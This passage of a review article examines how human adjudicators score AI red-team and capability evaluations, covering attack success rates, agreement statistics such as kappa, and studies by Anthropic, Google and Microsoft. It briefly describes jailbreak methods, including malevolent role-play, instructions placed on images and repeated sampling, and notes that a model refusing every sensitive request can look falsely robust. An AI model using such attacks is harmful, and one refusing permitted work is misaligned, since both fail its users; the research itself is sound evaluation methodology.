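# Validity and repeatability of human-adjudicated red-team and capability evaluations of AI

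## What human-adjudicated evaluations are and how their results are checked

A human-adjudicated evaluation of an AI system is a test in which people decide the result because there is no answer key. Software can mark a mathematics benchmark by comparing each answer with a stored solution. No such solution exists for whether a chatbot's reply was harmful or whether a plan it wrote would work, so a person, called the adjudicator, has to read the output and judge it. AI developers and governments rely on adjudicators' verdicts when they report how easily attackers can make a model misbehave and what the model can do. The value of these reports depends on whether the verdicts measure what they are said to measure and whether repeating the evaluation would give the same result.

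Whether an attack counts as a success can depend on who or what judges it, and by which rule. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) used automated attacks to push Llama-3, an openly available model from Meta, into answering requests that it would normally refuse. Asked for fake news, the model replied with an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Two safety classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI Moderation, flagged the story for violence, which counts as a successful attack. Two other AI judges (AI models that stand in for a human adjudicator) treated it as parody. Human adjudicators can disagree too. They would call the attack a success if they asked whether the model followed the request, but not if they asked whether the text could hurt anybody. The study's one human adjudicator used a written rule that excludes obvious jokes,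 but another team could reasonably write a different rule.

### From the task to the published claim

A human-adjudicated evaluation has seven parts: a task, the participants who attempt it, the AI system's output, a scoring criterion, an adjudicator, a method of aggregation and a published claim. People make choices that affect each part. In an early exercise at the AI developer Anthropic, the team documented its choices. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how 324 crowdworkers in the United States made 38,961 attempts to get an AI assistant to behave badly.

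Workers chose the topics of their open-ended conversations, which left gaps in the attacks they tried. The team saw no attacks that asked for malicious code, even though the models had been trained partly on computer code. The instructions had not mentioned that workers could try such attacks.

The participants affected the results as much as the instructions did. About 50 of the workers produced roughly 80 per cent of the attacks, and some workers were much better at attacking than others. Most earned a fee for each set of five conversations, so some reused a template, repeatedly asking for an insulting term that began with a particular letter and referred to a particular group. The success rate in such an exercise therefore depends on the attackers as well as the system.

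A model can answer the same message differently each time, so its output depends partly on chance. In the study, the worker saw two replies at every turn and picked the more harmful one, which doubled the opportunities to catch a bad reply.

Then comes the scoring criterion, the stated or implied rule for what counts as success. Ganguli and colleagues deliberately left "harmful" undefined, because they thought the concept too complex and subjective, and let each worker decide. This is holistic grading, scoring by overall judgement. The alternative is a rubric, a written list of criteria. Wan and colleagues wrote a short rule that varies with the stakes: for a request about weapons or hacking, an answer with steps towards the goal counts even if the steps would fail, while a fake news story counts only if it could plausibly do harm. (Wargamers have long faced the same choice, between an umpire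 who follows rules and one who uses judgement.)

In Ganguli and colleagues' study at Anthropic, workers first rated the success of their own attacks from 0 to 4, and three reviewers later rescored a sample of 1,000 conversations. Ganguli and colleagues admit that they did not know whether workers had the expertise to assess some of the answers; a worker who doesn't know chemistry, for example, cannot tell whether a recipe for methamphetamine would work.

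Aggregation combines many verdicts into one number, most often the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that the adjudicator or AI judge counts as successful. Evaluators have to decide which scores on a five-point scale count as success and how many tries each request gets. The number of tries can affect the rate more than anything else. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on testing AI systems under attack, calculates the rate for an attack that works once in 100 tries. With one try per request, the success rate is 1 per cent. With 392 tries per request, where one working try is enough to count as a success, it is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98 per cent.

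A published claim can depend on which measure the paper reports. Ganguli and colleagues measured the same attacks with the workers' own ratings and with a harmlessness score from an AI judge trained on the workers' choices between replies. Attack success showed no clear trend with model size in the workers' ratings, but models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they grew when measured by the harmlessness score. The abstract reports the trend from the harmlessness score. Neither result is wrong, but someone who read only the abstract would not know that the workers' ratings showed no clear trend.

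Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish between describing a result and evaluating a system. "Adjudicators counted 40 per cent of these attempts as successful" is a description that nobody can dispute once the counting is done. Calling the system unsafe is an evaluation, and it needs a further argument that the attempts and the success criterion represent what people mean by safety.

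### Finding a flaw and estimating a rate

Adjudicators work on two main kinds of test. A red-team exercise is an organised attempt to find an AI system's weaknesses by making it fail or cause harm. A capability evaluation tests what an AI system, or a person using it, can do. Experts might grade a research plan that a model wrote, or the work of volunteers in an uplift trial, which compares how people perform a task with and without AI help. If participants are unskilled or hurried, a red-team exercise makes the system look safer than it is, and a capability evaluation makes it look less capable than it is, which can be just as falsely reassuring.

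Red teaming began as a way of finding flaws, and one verified example is enough to show that a flaw exists. If a model has once given out working instructions for a weapon, it can do so, whatever further sampling finds. Somebody competent must check that the instructions would work, but the number of attempts matters much less. Anthropic's own staff, probing the models informally, found that they could get harmful output by asking a model to play a malevolent character. Ganguli and colleagues report that this type of attack was missing from the dataset of nearly 39,000 attempts.

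It is also easy to show that an attack can succeed at least once. *Attack Atlas* (2024), a critique of red teaming from the practitioner's side, argues that academic exercises often end as soon as one attack works, even though people who run such systems already expect some attack to work. Practitioners want to know how often attacks succeed, and Chouldechova and colleagues note that red teams increasingly report attack success rates.

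Reporting a success rate requires much more than reporting an example, because researchers must first define the population of attempts and then sample from it. Suppose one team gives 50 testers an hour each to try whatever they like, and another gives five experts ten hours each on a single kind of attack. Both teams spend 50 hours on the same model, but there is no reason to expect their success rates to match. Stanford AIMS Lab uses this comparison to show a trade-off between breadth and depth. Its chapter recommends specifying in writing, before testing begins, the kinds of attack, the minimum number of each, their difficulty and the scoring rubric. Unstructured testing remains useful for discovering failures that nobody thought to specify.

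Measuring a success rate also requires consistent scoring, because small errors can distort the rate substantially when successes are rare. If 5 per cent of attacks on a model succeed, an adjudicator who identifies all of them but also scores 5 per cent of the failed attacks as successes will report a rate of nearly 10 per cent. The same errors would matter less if the aim were to find flaws, since somebody would recheck each finding before announcing it.

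### Validity, repeatability and reproducibility

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the conclusion drawn from a score. Repeatability is whether the same adjudicators, given the same material and procedure, reach the same result again. Reproducibility is whether a different team, with different adjudicators or participants, reaches the same result. Writers on measurement often group repeatability and reproducibility under "reliability", along with the agreement between adjudicators in a single run. The distinction matters in practice because rescoring old transcripts tests repeatability at most and cannot show what would happen with new attackers.

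A measurement can be repeatable but inaccurate. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, another chapter of the same textbook, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees high. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example closer to red teaming, in which a team defines an undesirable reply as one that contains the word "hibiscus". Any two adjudicators would agree perfectly, this year and next, but the score would have no connection with safety.

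Realistic cases are harder to spot. In one of the Anthropic conversations, a worker asked for personal information and the assistant supplied a name and a street address. Three adjudicators with only the transcript might well all score that as a leak of private data, but Ganguli and colleagues looked up the address and found that the model had invented it. Wan and colleagues ran into a related problem during their scoring. An adjudicator who can program can tell whether a piece of code would run, but may accept a fabricated claim about the history of an unfamiliar country. Adjudicators who all have the same gap in their knowledge will agree, and adding more of them makes the agreement look more impressive without correcting the shared error, because extra adjudicators only average out random differences between people.

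Agreement within one group is also a poor guide to reproducibility. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings* recommends collecting labels from two separate pools of people, for instance experts and laypeople, and measuring agreement both between the pools and within each. Raters in each pool might agree closely with one another but disagree with the other pool about the same material. If the second pool consists of experts whose ratings are consistent, the comparison also gives some evidence about validity.

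### How researchers measure agreement

The simplest statistic is percent agreement, the share of items to which two adjudicators give the same score. But adjudicators can agree by luck, and chance agreement is higher when one answer is rare. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog gives the example of two labellers who ignore the pictures they are labelling and each roll a die, saying "yes" only on a six. They agree 72 per cent of the time, nearly always because both said "no". If they each roll two dice and say "yes" only on a double six, they agree about 95 per cent of the time. (The blog gives 85 per cent, which is an arithmetic error.)

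Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for this. It is defined for two adjudicators as

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the agreement observed and Pₑ the agreement that chance would produce if each adjudicator kept the same overall proportion of "yes" verdicts but handed them out at random. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would give, and a negative value means that the two agree less than chance would predict.

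Suppose two adjudicators, A and B, score the same 100 responses. Each calls ten of them successful attacks, and five responses are in both sets of ten.

| | B: success | B: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: success | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| A: failure | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The two adjudicators agree on 90 of the 100 responses, with 5 that both mark "success" and 85 that both mark "failure". By chance, both would mark "success" with probability 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01 and "failure" with probability 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81, so the expected chance agreement is 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Each adjudicator would publish an attack success rate of 10 per cent, but only 5 of the 10 successes each counted would be the same.

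Percent agreement can be badly misleading, as data from Wan and colleagues show. Their human adjudicator found 48 successes in 1,040 responses. OpenAI Moderation agreed with the adjudicator on all but 80 responses, or 92 per cent, but its kappa was only 0.21. The team also tried ToxiGuardrail, a classifier for toxic language, but dropped it from the comparison after it flagged only three responses, none of them among the 48. Although ToxiGuardrail missed every success, it agreed with the adjudicator on 95 per cent of the responses, more than OpenAI Moderation did, and its kappa works out at just below zero.

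Kappa depends on how common successful attacks are. Two adjudicators who independently classify 95 per cent of true successes and 95 per cent of true failures correctly will agree on 90.5 per cent of responses whatever the mix. But their kappa will be 0.81 if half the attacks truly succeed, 0.45 if one in 20 does, and 0.14 if one in 100 does. A team that tests a robust model will therefore tend to report a lower kappa than a team that tests a weak one, even when their adjudicators are equally accurate. The lower kappa does not by itself show that the adjudicators were less careful.

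Statisticians call this the kappa paradox or prevalence paradox, and many regard it as a defect. The objection described in *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* is that two experts may both call most cases negative because most cases are negative, yet kappa treats their correct agreement as chance. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms reported on social media, kappa fell to 0.000 on subsets where one annotator always chose the more common label, although the two annotators mostly agreed.

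The complaint is partly fair, but the low values are also informative. When one attack in 100 succeeds, only about 16 per cent of the "success" verdicts from those 95-per-cent-accurate adjudicators are correct, which matters to anyone interpreting the attack success rate. Similarly, an annotator who always gives the same label has given no evidence of being able to tell the two labels apart.

Fleiss's kappa handles more than two adjudicators. For each response, it calculates the share of adjudicator pairs who agree (if two of three adjudicators say "success", one pair in three agrees). It then averages that share over all responses and corrects for chance using the pooled proportions of each score. Krippendorff's alpha is α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected from chance. It can be used when some scores are missing, and it can treat a 3 against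 a 4 as a smaller disagreement than a 0 against a 4, whereas the ordinary kappas treat both as equal disagreements. On the 100 responses above, alpha is 0.45, practically the same as kappa, and it falls in the same way when successes are rare.

Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement differently from kappa, so it stays high when one label dominates. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these statistics, describes AC1 as more stable for lopsided data. For red teaming, that stability has drawbacks as well as benefits. AC1 is 0.88 for the worked example, twice the kappa, but it is also 0.95 for ToxiGuardrail, which found nothing.

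When successes are rare, no single coefficient is safe on its own. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports percent agreement beside kappa and alpha for this reason. James also asks for confidence intervals and points out that the thresholds behind labels such as "moderate" and "substantial" agreement are not universally accepted. The interval is wide in the worked example, where the usual large-sample formula puts kappa between about 0.16 and 0.73. It would be best to print the four counts in the table as well, since they take little space and let a reader calculate every two-adjudicator statistic above.

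## When a judged score supports a comparison between AI systems

People who read an attack success rate usually want to compare it with another one, to learn whether a new model is safer than the old one or whether one attack works better than another. In the workshop paper *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argued that evaluators generally should not compare these rates across time, settings or systems. The full paper (Chouldechova and colleagues, 2026) is less strict and gives two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful. The rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare (conceptual coherence), and they must validly measure those quantities (measurement validity).

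### Whether two rates estimate comparable quantities

The paper explains conceptual coherence with a hypothetical medical trial in which 65 per cent of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40 per cent on standard care. Doctors treat these figures as estimates for a wider population. Before they call the new treatment better, they must also decide that three-year survival is the right measure and that other outcomes, such as side effects, matter less. If the researchers had compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on standard care, nobody would accept the result, however many patients took part.

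Some red-teaming papers compare success rates that were measured in different ways. The main example in Chouldechova and colleagues is a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues of attacks on Meta's Llama 2. An attack that adds a specially tuned string of text to each request succeeded on 31 per cent of requests. Huang and colleagues' own method, which varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words, succeeded on 89 per cent. But the first attack was judged on one response per request, while their method generated 392 and used software to pick the most promising one for the AI judge. With 392 tries, an attack that works 1 per cent of the time can have about a 98 per cent chance of working at least once.

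To separate the effect of the settings from that of the number of tries, Chouldechova's team collected 49 responses to each of 100 requests under each setting. On the larger of two chat models, the success rate for a single try stayed near 20 per cent under nearly all settings. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose as the settings became more random, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one. The team also sent the smaller model 160 requests with no attack added, 50 times each at a very random setting, and 83 per cent succeeded at least once. An earlier study had reported 88 per cent for the best of 17 attacks on that model. The two studies used different AI judges, so this comparison is also loose, but it suggests that repeated tries account for much of the apparent power of sophisticated attacks.

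The choice of requests can also make a comparison meaningless. Evaluators sometimes report that a model is more vulnerable on adult content than on hate speech without checking that the two sets of requests are equally difficult. If they aren't, the difference in scores may come from the difficulty of the requests rather than their subject.

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that evaluators specify what they want to estimate in a "probabilistic threat model". It has three parts: a success criterion s, which equals 1 if a response is truly undesirable and 0 if it isn't; a distribution D of the requests that attackers might make; and the conditions C, such as the attackers' resources and information. With one try per request, the quantity to estimate is

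α = Pr[s(R, P) = 1]

where P is a random request from D and R is the system's response to it under conditions C. A published attack success rate is an estimate of α. If two rates differ in the system and also in the number of tries, the requests or the criterion, nobody can tell which of these produced the gap.

Evaluators cannot consult s directly, so they use the verdicts of an adjudicator or an AI judge instead. They also use a finite list of requests in place of D. Measurement validity depends on how closely the verdicts match s and how well the list represents D.

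### From harmfulness to a score

Harmfulness is what social scientists call a construct, an abstract quality that nobody can observe directly. The procedure for measuring it is its operationalisation, which includes the adjudicators' instructions, the rubric and the rule for combining scores. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that AI researchers often go straight from the construct to the procedure. They recommend that evaluators define exactly what they will count before choosing adjudicators.

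Their example is text that demeans social groups. Evaluators would choose the groups (perhaps women, people over 40 and people with disabilities) and then list observable patterns, such as comparing a group to animals or a disease. They would recruit adjudicators and write guidelines only after that.

A written definition makes it easier to see what people disagree about. People with disabilities might object that the definition omits being called "inspirational", which they find demeaning. That is a dispute about the construct, and training the adjudicators better will not settle it. If adjudicators keep overlooking animal comparisons, the procedure is at fault and training may well help. Wallach and colleagues criticise two widely used tests of stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, for giving crowdworkers only a general definition, which left them to decide whether a true generalisation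 about a group counts as a stereotype.

Misuse evaluations have a similar gap. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), red-team exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, and their reports rarely include a baseline showing what a motivated person could do with an ordinary web search. An adjudicator's correct verdict that a response contains dangerous chemistry is good evidence that the system is willing to discuss it, but weak evidence of how much the system adds to an attacker's abilities, because the attacker might have found the same chemistry elsewhere.

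### Kinds of validity evidence

Nobody can look up the true harmfulness of a response, so evaluators have to use several kinds of evidence to argue that a harmfulness score is valid. Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds, and most of the examples below are theirs.

| Kind of validity | What evaluators check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Whether the definition and procedure look reasonable | A colleague notices that a list of demeaning language omits common slurs |
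| Content | Whether the test covers the construct and nothing else | A reader finds innocent requests in a set of "harmful" ones |
| Convergent | Whether scores resemble those from another validated measure of the same or a similar construct | Adjudicators and a validated classifier find similar amounts of demeaning text |
| Discriminant | Whether scores differ from measures of unrelated things | Scores for mathematical reasoning should not depend on how often particular numbers appear in the training data |
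| Hypothesis | Whether scores confirm something already known about the construct | Text that scores as demeaning should be a common source of user complaints |
| Predictive | Whether scores predict a related fact outside the test | High scores should predict that the user's message mentioned one of the groups |
| Consequential | What follows from making and using the measurements | A filter that uses the scores blocks people who want help writing about their own lives |

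The most obvious check would be to compare the scores with an accepted standard, a test of criterion validity. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of evidence on whether AI systems might escape human control, omits this check because no such standard exists for the constructs it covers. Developers often use human verdicts as the standard for testing an AI judge, which assumes those verdicts are valid.

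Content validity is easier to check, because anybody can read the requests. One study reported that attacks in the category "Political Activities" succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on two OpenAI models, although OpenAI's policy prohibited such use. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests in that category with the policy and judged that answering would clearly violate it in one case, be borderline in seven and clearly be acceptable in two. Many of the requests begin with "Can you", and a model that replies "yes" and asks for details has not yet produced any campaign material. This audit is also a human judgement, made by people arguing for a position, but they print every request with their reasons, so readers can dispute each judgement.

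Scores can also rise for the wrong reason. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that AI help may raise people's scores by making their work longer or more fluent, without improving the skill the trial is meant to measure. In red teaming, as Stanford AIMS Lab points out, a model that refuses every sensitive request will look robust even if it is merely unhelpful. Evaluators can check for this by including harmless requests and counting how many the model refuses.

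### Errors that differ between systems

Even with a well-chosen set of requests, a comparison is not valid if the adjudicator makes different mistakes on different systems. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each face 100 attacks, and 50 attacks truly succeed on each. The adjudicator judges 80 of each system's 100 responses correctly.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
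| True successes that the adjudicator counts as successes | 38 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| True failures that the adjudicator counts as successes | 8 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Reported attack success rate | 46% | 60% |

System B looks considerably less safe, although the two systems are equally vulnerable and the adjudicator is equally accurate on both. In general,

expected attack success rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

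where TPR is the share of true successes that the adjudicator counts as successes, and FPR is the share of true failures that the adjudicator counts as successes. Anyone who knows both error rates can recover the true rate as α = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR), which gives 0.5 for both systems here. To estimate the error rates, evaluators need trustworthy verdicts on a sample of responses from each system. An overall accuracy figure is not enough.

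The paper cites a study of two automated judges, one that followed fixed rules and one that used GPT-4. Both often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake on other models. Using the same adjudicators and rubric for every system does not prevent such errors. An identical procedure isn't always necessary either. Evaluators who compare toxic speech in English and French need one definition of toxic speech, but adjudicators and instructions suited to each language.

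### How many adjudicators a comparison needs

Adjudicators also make random errors, and averaging over more adjudicators reduces these. Generalisability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed for educational testing, helps to work out how many adjudicators are needed. It divides the variance of scores among its sources, whereas older test theory treats all error as a single quantity (*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, 2025).

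Scores in a human-adjudicated evaluation vary partly because the systems differ. They also vary because some adjudicators are more severe than others, some requests are harder than others, and an adjudicator may score the same response differently a week later. These sources can interact, for example when one adjudicator particularly dislikes one system's style. Generalizability theory defines reliability as the variance between systems divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance of the averaged scores.

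The following numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose the variance between systems is 4, the variance between adjudicators is 4 (all of it due to severity) and the remainder is 12. If the same n adjudicators score every system, a severe adjudicator lowers every system's score equally and the gaps between systems stay the same. Only the remainder counts as error, and averaging divides it by n:

reliability = 4 / (4 + 12/n)

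A reliability of 0.8, which is a common target, therefore needs 12 adjudicators. If each system has its own n adjudicators, one system may happen to get a severe group. Severity then counts as error as well:

reliability = 4 / (4 + 16/n)

Now 0.8 needs 16 adjudicators for each system. With five systems, that means 80 people instead of 12.

Using the same adjudicators for every system helps only with comparisons between systems. If a developer wants to know whether a system's score is below a fixed safety threshold, the adjudicators' severity still counts as error. When it isn't practical for every adjudicator to score everything, evaluators can overlap their assignments and fit a model that estimates each adjudicator's severity and corrects for it. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of AI essay grading, uses a model of this type.

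The worked example assumes that the remaining errors are independent from one adjudicator to the next, which would be roughly true if each of them scored different responses. The formula in Stanford AIMS Lab's chapter on reliability keeps the sources apart. For shared items and adjudicators, the error is

(system × item variance) / items + (system × adjudicator variance) / adjudicators + (remaining variance) / (items × adjudicators)

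Suppose that 6 of the 12 units of remaining variance come from how well each system happens to do on a particular request. If all the adjudicators read the same single response from each system, adding more adjudicators does not reduce those 6 units, so reliability cannot exceed 4 / (4 + 6) = 0.4.

Collecting more items has a similar limit when there is only one adjudicator. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) analysed 350,000 verdicts by AI judges. On MT-Bench, a set of test conversations, a single judge's reliability could not exceed about 0.80, however many items were used. Adding three judges chosen to test the method, one of them deliberately weak, lowered the limit to 0.60. The limit nearly disappeared when judges chose between two responses instead of scoring each one, but then a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first. This is a single-author preprint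 about AI judges, so its figures may not apply to people, although the algebra behind the limit does.

A reliability of 0.8 may also be too low to distinguish two systems with similar scores. In the worked example with 12 shared adjudicators, each system's average has an error variance of 1, so the gap between two systems has an error variance of 2. The 95 per cent margin on the gap is 1.96 × √2, or about 2.8 points, while the standard deviation between systems is 2 points. If the systems' true scores follow a normal distribution, about two-thirds of pairs differ by less than the margin. Anand found a similar problem in published work, where the median of 60 reported improvements was 0.28 points on a five-point scale, but the smallest gap that the benchmarks could reliably detect was at least 0.41.

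Evaluators can estimate these variances only if they collected the right data. According to *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), if one AI judge with one set of instructions scored everything, no later statistic can separate the judge's errors from the other sources of variance. The same applies when one human adjudicator scored everything. Repeat scores must also come from new judgements. In Anand's study, 99.8 per cent of the repeat requests at first returned a stored copy of the earlier verdict, which made the AI judges look perfectly consistent. A human adjudicator who remembers last week's scores could also look more consistent than they are.

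Adding adjudicators does not remove a bias they all share, and that bias can raise the reported reliability. If every adjudicator gives two extra points to fluent writing, those points appear in the analysis as a real difference between systems.

### Discovery and standardisation

Many red teamers would object that measurement is not the purpose of their work. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) list "AI red teaming is not safety benchmarking" among eight lessons from their experience at Microsoft. They argue that benchmarks measure known harms, while new capabilities can bring harms that nobody has yet defined.

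In one of their cases, a model that accepts both text and images usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities but often complied when the team placed the instructions on top of an image. A protocol that specified only typed requests would have missed this. In another case, the team connected a language model to speech software and built an automated scammer that could hold a conversation with its victim. A fixed list of written requests probably would not have revealed that risk.

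The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes red teams' ability to adapt to the system they are testing as a key advantage. Standardisation can narrow both the methods of attack and the idea of harm. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) asks who gets to define problematic behaviour. A criterion that evaluators fix in advance will leave out harms that only other people would have recognised.

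This is a good defence of unstructured testing, although Bullwinkel and colleagues support it with case studies rather than an experiment comparing structured and unstructured teams. Chouldechova and colleagues, who also all work at Microsoft, accept most of this defence. They say their argument does not apply to red teaming that looks for examples of undesirable behaviour without trying to quantify it.

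The defence holds for the claim that a system can fail in a particular way, provided that somebody competent has verified the failure, and for the claim that existing tests overlook some kind of harm. It does not hold for claims that one system is safer than another, that a new version has improved, or that a failure is rare. It also does not hold for the claim that risks are low because a team found none. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns against this inference, partly because a team's composition and instructions can change what it finds. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes the main aim of red teaming as a comprehensive view of a system's "harm surface". A team that claims to have achieved this has to define the whole surface, which raises the problem of defining D again.

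Evaluators can search for new failures and then build fixed tests from what they find. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) recommends this where possible. The tests can become outdated, and if a developer trains a model on the test requests, a better score may no longer mean a safer model. Evaluators therefore have to keep searching for new failures while they use the fixed tests.

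A fair comparison doesn't require a fixed list of requests, either. Evaluators could give similar teams the same time and access to each system, let them attack however they like, and estimate the chance that such a team finds a serious failure within ten hours. This chance is well defined because the conditions C can include the attackers' skill and resources. Measuring it would be expensive because teams differ, so each system would need several of them. With only one team per system, evaluators couldn't tell whether a failure was due to a weak system or a strong team.

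## How far adjudicators agree, and whether repeated evaluations match

In Anthropic's 2022 red-team exercise, the attackers rated their own success, so Ganguli and colleagues checked whether other people would give the same ratings. They had three freelancers from Upwork read each of 1,000 randomly chosen conversations and rate how well the attacker had succeeded in making the assistant "say something bad", using the attackers' scale from 0 to 4. Half the conversations came from a 52-billion-parameter model that had only a prompt to keep it harmless, and half from a model of the same size trained with human feedback.

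Fleiss's kappa was 0.32 across the three reviewers and the attacker. It rose to 0.49 when Ganguli and colleagues reduced the scale to two values, counting scores of 3 and 4 as success, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker's rating. They interpret these results as "poor to fair agreement" on what a successful attack is, and note that an earlier study of attacks on chatbots also found low agreement.

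Attackers rated about 35 per cent of all their attacks as successes. If the same share of the reviewed conversations were rated successes, a kappa of 0.49 would mean that two people gave the same verdict on about 77 per cent of them. When one person called an attack a success, a second would agree about two times in three.

Anthropic gave the reviewers a shared Slack channel, partly to support them because they spent their working day reading unpleasant conversations. They could ask questions and share examples there, which may have raised their agreement. Agreement was lower when the attackers' ratings were included, perhaps because the attackers knew what they had been trying to achieve and had picked the more harmful of two replies at every turn.

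### Adjudicators from the targeted group

Two years later, a team at Google tried to get better verdicts by matching adjudicators to the content of the conversations they judged. In *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), 225 red teamers held 8,360 conversations, trying in each to make one of the company's models break a specific rule of its content policy. If an attack targeted a particular gender or ethnic group, the adjudicators came from that group. Medical professionals judged the medical conversations, and fact-checkers judged those about public affairs.

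Two adjudicators rated each conversation on a four-point scale, from "definitely not broken" to "definitely broken", and wrote down their reasons. If their ratings were two or more points apart, an arbitrator read the conversation and both sets of reasons, then added a third rating. The team kept all three.

To see what the matching changed, the team also collected ratings from people outside the targeted group. The table gives the share of conversations in which each set of adjudicators thought the model had definitely or probably broken the rule.

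| Rule | Adjudicators outside the group | Adjudicators inside the group |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 41% | 50% |
| Stereotypes | 41% | 44% |
| Both together | 39% | 45% |

Only the hate speech gap is statistically significant when the rules are taken separately. The combined figure for outsiders is doubtful. It is 30 per cent in the paper's text and 39 per cent in its table, but combining two rates of 41 per cent should give 41 per cent. The gap would be 15 points based on the figure in the text, but between 3 and 9 points based on the separate rows.

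Insiders and outsiders also seemed to object to different things. Insiders more often flagged indirect references to their group and "positive" stereotypes, while outsiders more often flagged conversations in which the model failed to challenge something offensive the user said. Outsiders also gave the model more credit for refusals and disclaimers. These observations come from reading a sample of the written reasons, so they are weaker evidence than the rates. Matching the attackers, rather than the adjudicators, to the targeted group made no significant difference to how often attacks succeeded.

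The evidence about arbitration is entirely qualitative. Weidinger and colleagues found that arbitrators usually weighed both arguments and then gave reasons of their own, "somewhat like a judge writing a verdict". They give no figures for how often the arbitrator changed the outcome or how often a second arbitrator would have reached the same verdict, and nobody has shown that arbitrators' decisions are repeatable.

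Overall agreement in STAR was similar to that in Anthropic's study. STAR's Krippendorff's alpha was 0.50 on the four-point scale and 0.47 when scores were merged into two values. Merging scores raised agreement in Anthropic's study but not in STAR, probably because the two studies used different statistics. Merging removes near misses, which Anthropic's statistic, Fleiss's kappa, counts as full disagreements but alpha may already have discounted.

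Weidinger and colleagues call the agreement they found "reasonable", although Ganguli and colleagues had called very similar numbers "poor to fair". On the widely cited scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, values between 0.41 and 0.60 are "moderate".

### When disagreement is information

Some of the disagreement in STAR came from gaps in the instructions. Adjudicators differed over whether a fictional story containing harmful stereotypes broke the rules. Some also blamed the attacker, rather than the model, when a reply became harmful only after a long effort to trick it. Google could settle both questions by adding a sentence or two to the policy. Such an addition seems less likely to settle whether a flattering stereotype is offensive, because adjudicators from the group it describes may know something about how others use it. A rule telling them to ignore that knowledge would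 raise agreement, but their ratings would no longer reflect what they know.

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue that how to treat disagreement depends on the task. If people count how often the name "Susan" appears in a document, anyone with a different count has probably made a mistake. If they label photographs, guidelines can define the categories, but some pictures will still be ambiguous. If they decide whether a sentence is sexist, they must draw on their own experience, so the spread of answers is part of the result. Even in the last case, tired raters and unclear instructions add errors, which Kraus and Kroll recommend reducing with practice rounds, short sessions and pilot studies before anyone interprets the remaining disagreement.

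They also cite a cautionary example from television research. A team at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote a scheme for classifying violence on television and concentrated on getting its raters to agree. The raters did agree, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category of violence as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would accept.

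Kraus and Kroll conclude that evaluators should rely on people's intuitions about vague concepts rather than try to define them exhaustively. Wallach and colleagues advise nearly the opposite, which is to start from an exact definition. Neither works as a general rule. A developer who claims that a model broke rule 4 of its policy needs a precise rule 4, and disagreement about whether the model broke it is mostly error. But a claim that users will find the model's replies acceptable is about what people think, and a detailed definition could make that harder to find out.

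*The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) uses "variation" instead of "disagreement", because "disagreement" implies that two views cannot both be right. Labels may vary because an item is ambiguous, the rater is unsure, or several answers are correct.

Two or three ratings per item are too few to reveal a pattern of this kind, so *DICES Dataset* (2023) provides many safety ratings for each of its chatbot conversations, along with the raters' gender, age group and racial or ethnic group. It records how the votes in each group were distributed rather than a single verdict, so researchers can compare ways of combining the votes.

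The method of combining votes matters. Suppose that a reply describes a group that makes up 20 per cent of the public, and that 70 per cent of the group and 20 per cent of everybody else find the reply harmful. Overall, 30 per cent of people find it harmful. A panel of three people picked at random would call it harmful by majority vote about 22 per cent of the time, so two such panels would reach opposite verdicts about one time in three, although nobody's opinion had changed. A panel of 100 would almost always vote "not harmful". That verdict would be highly reproducible, but it would not show that most of the people the reply describes find it harmful.

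### High agreement under a structured rubric

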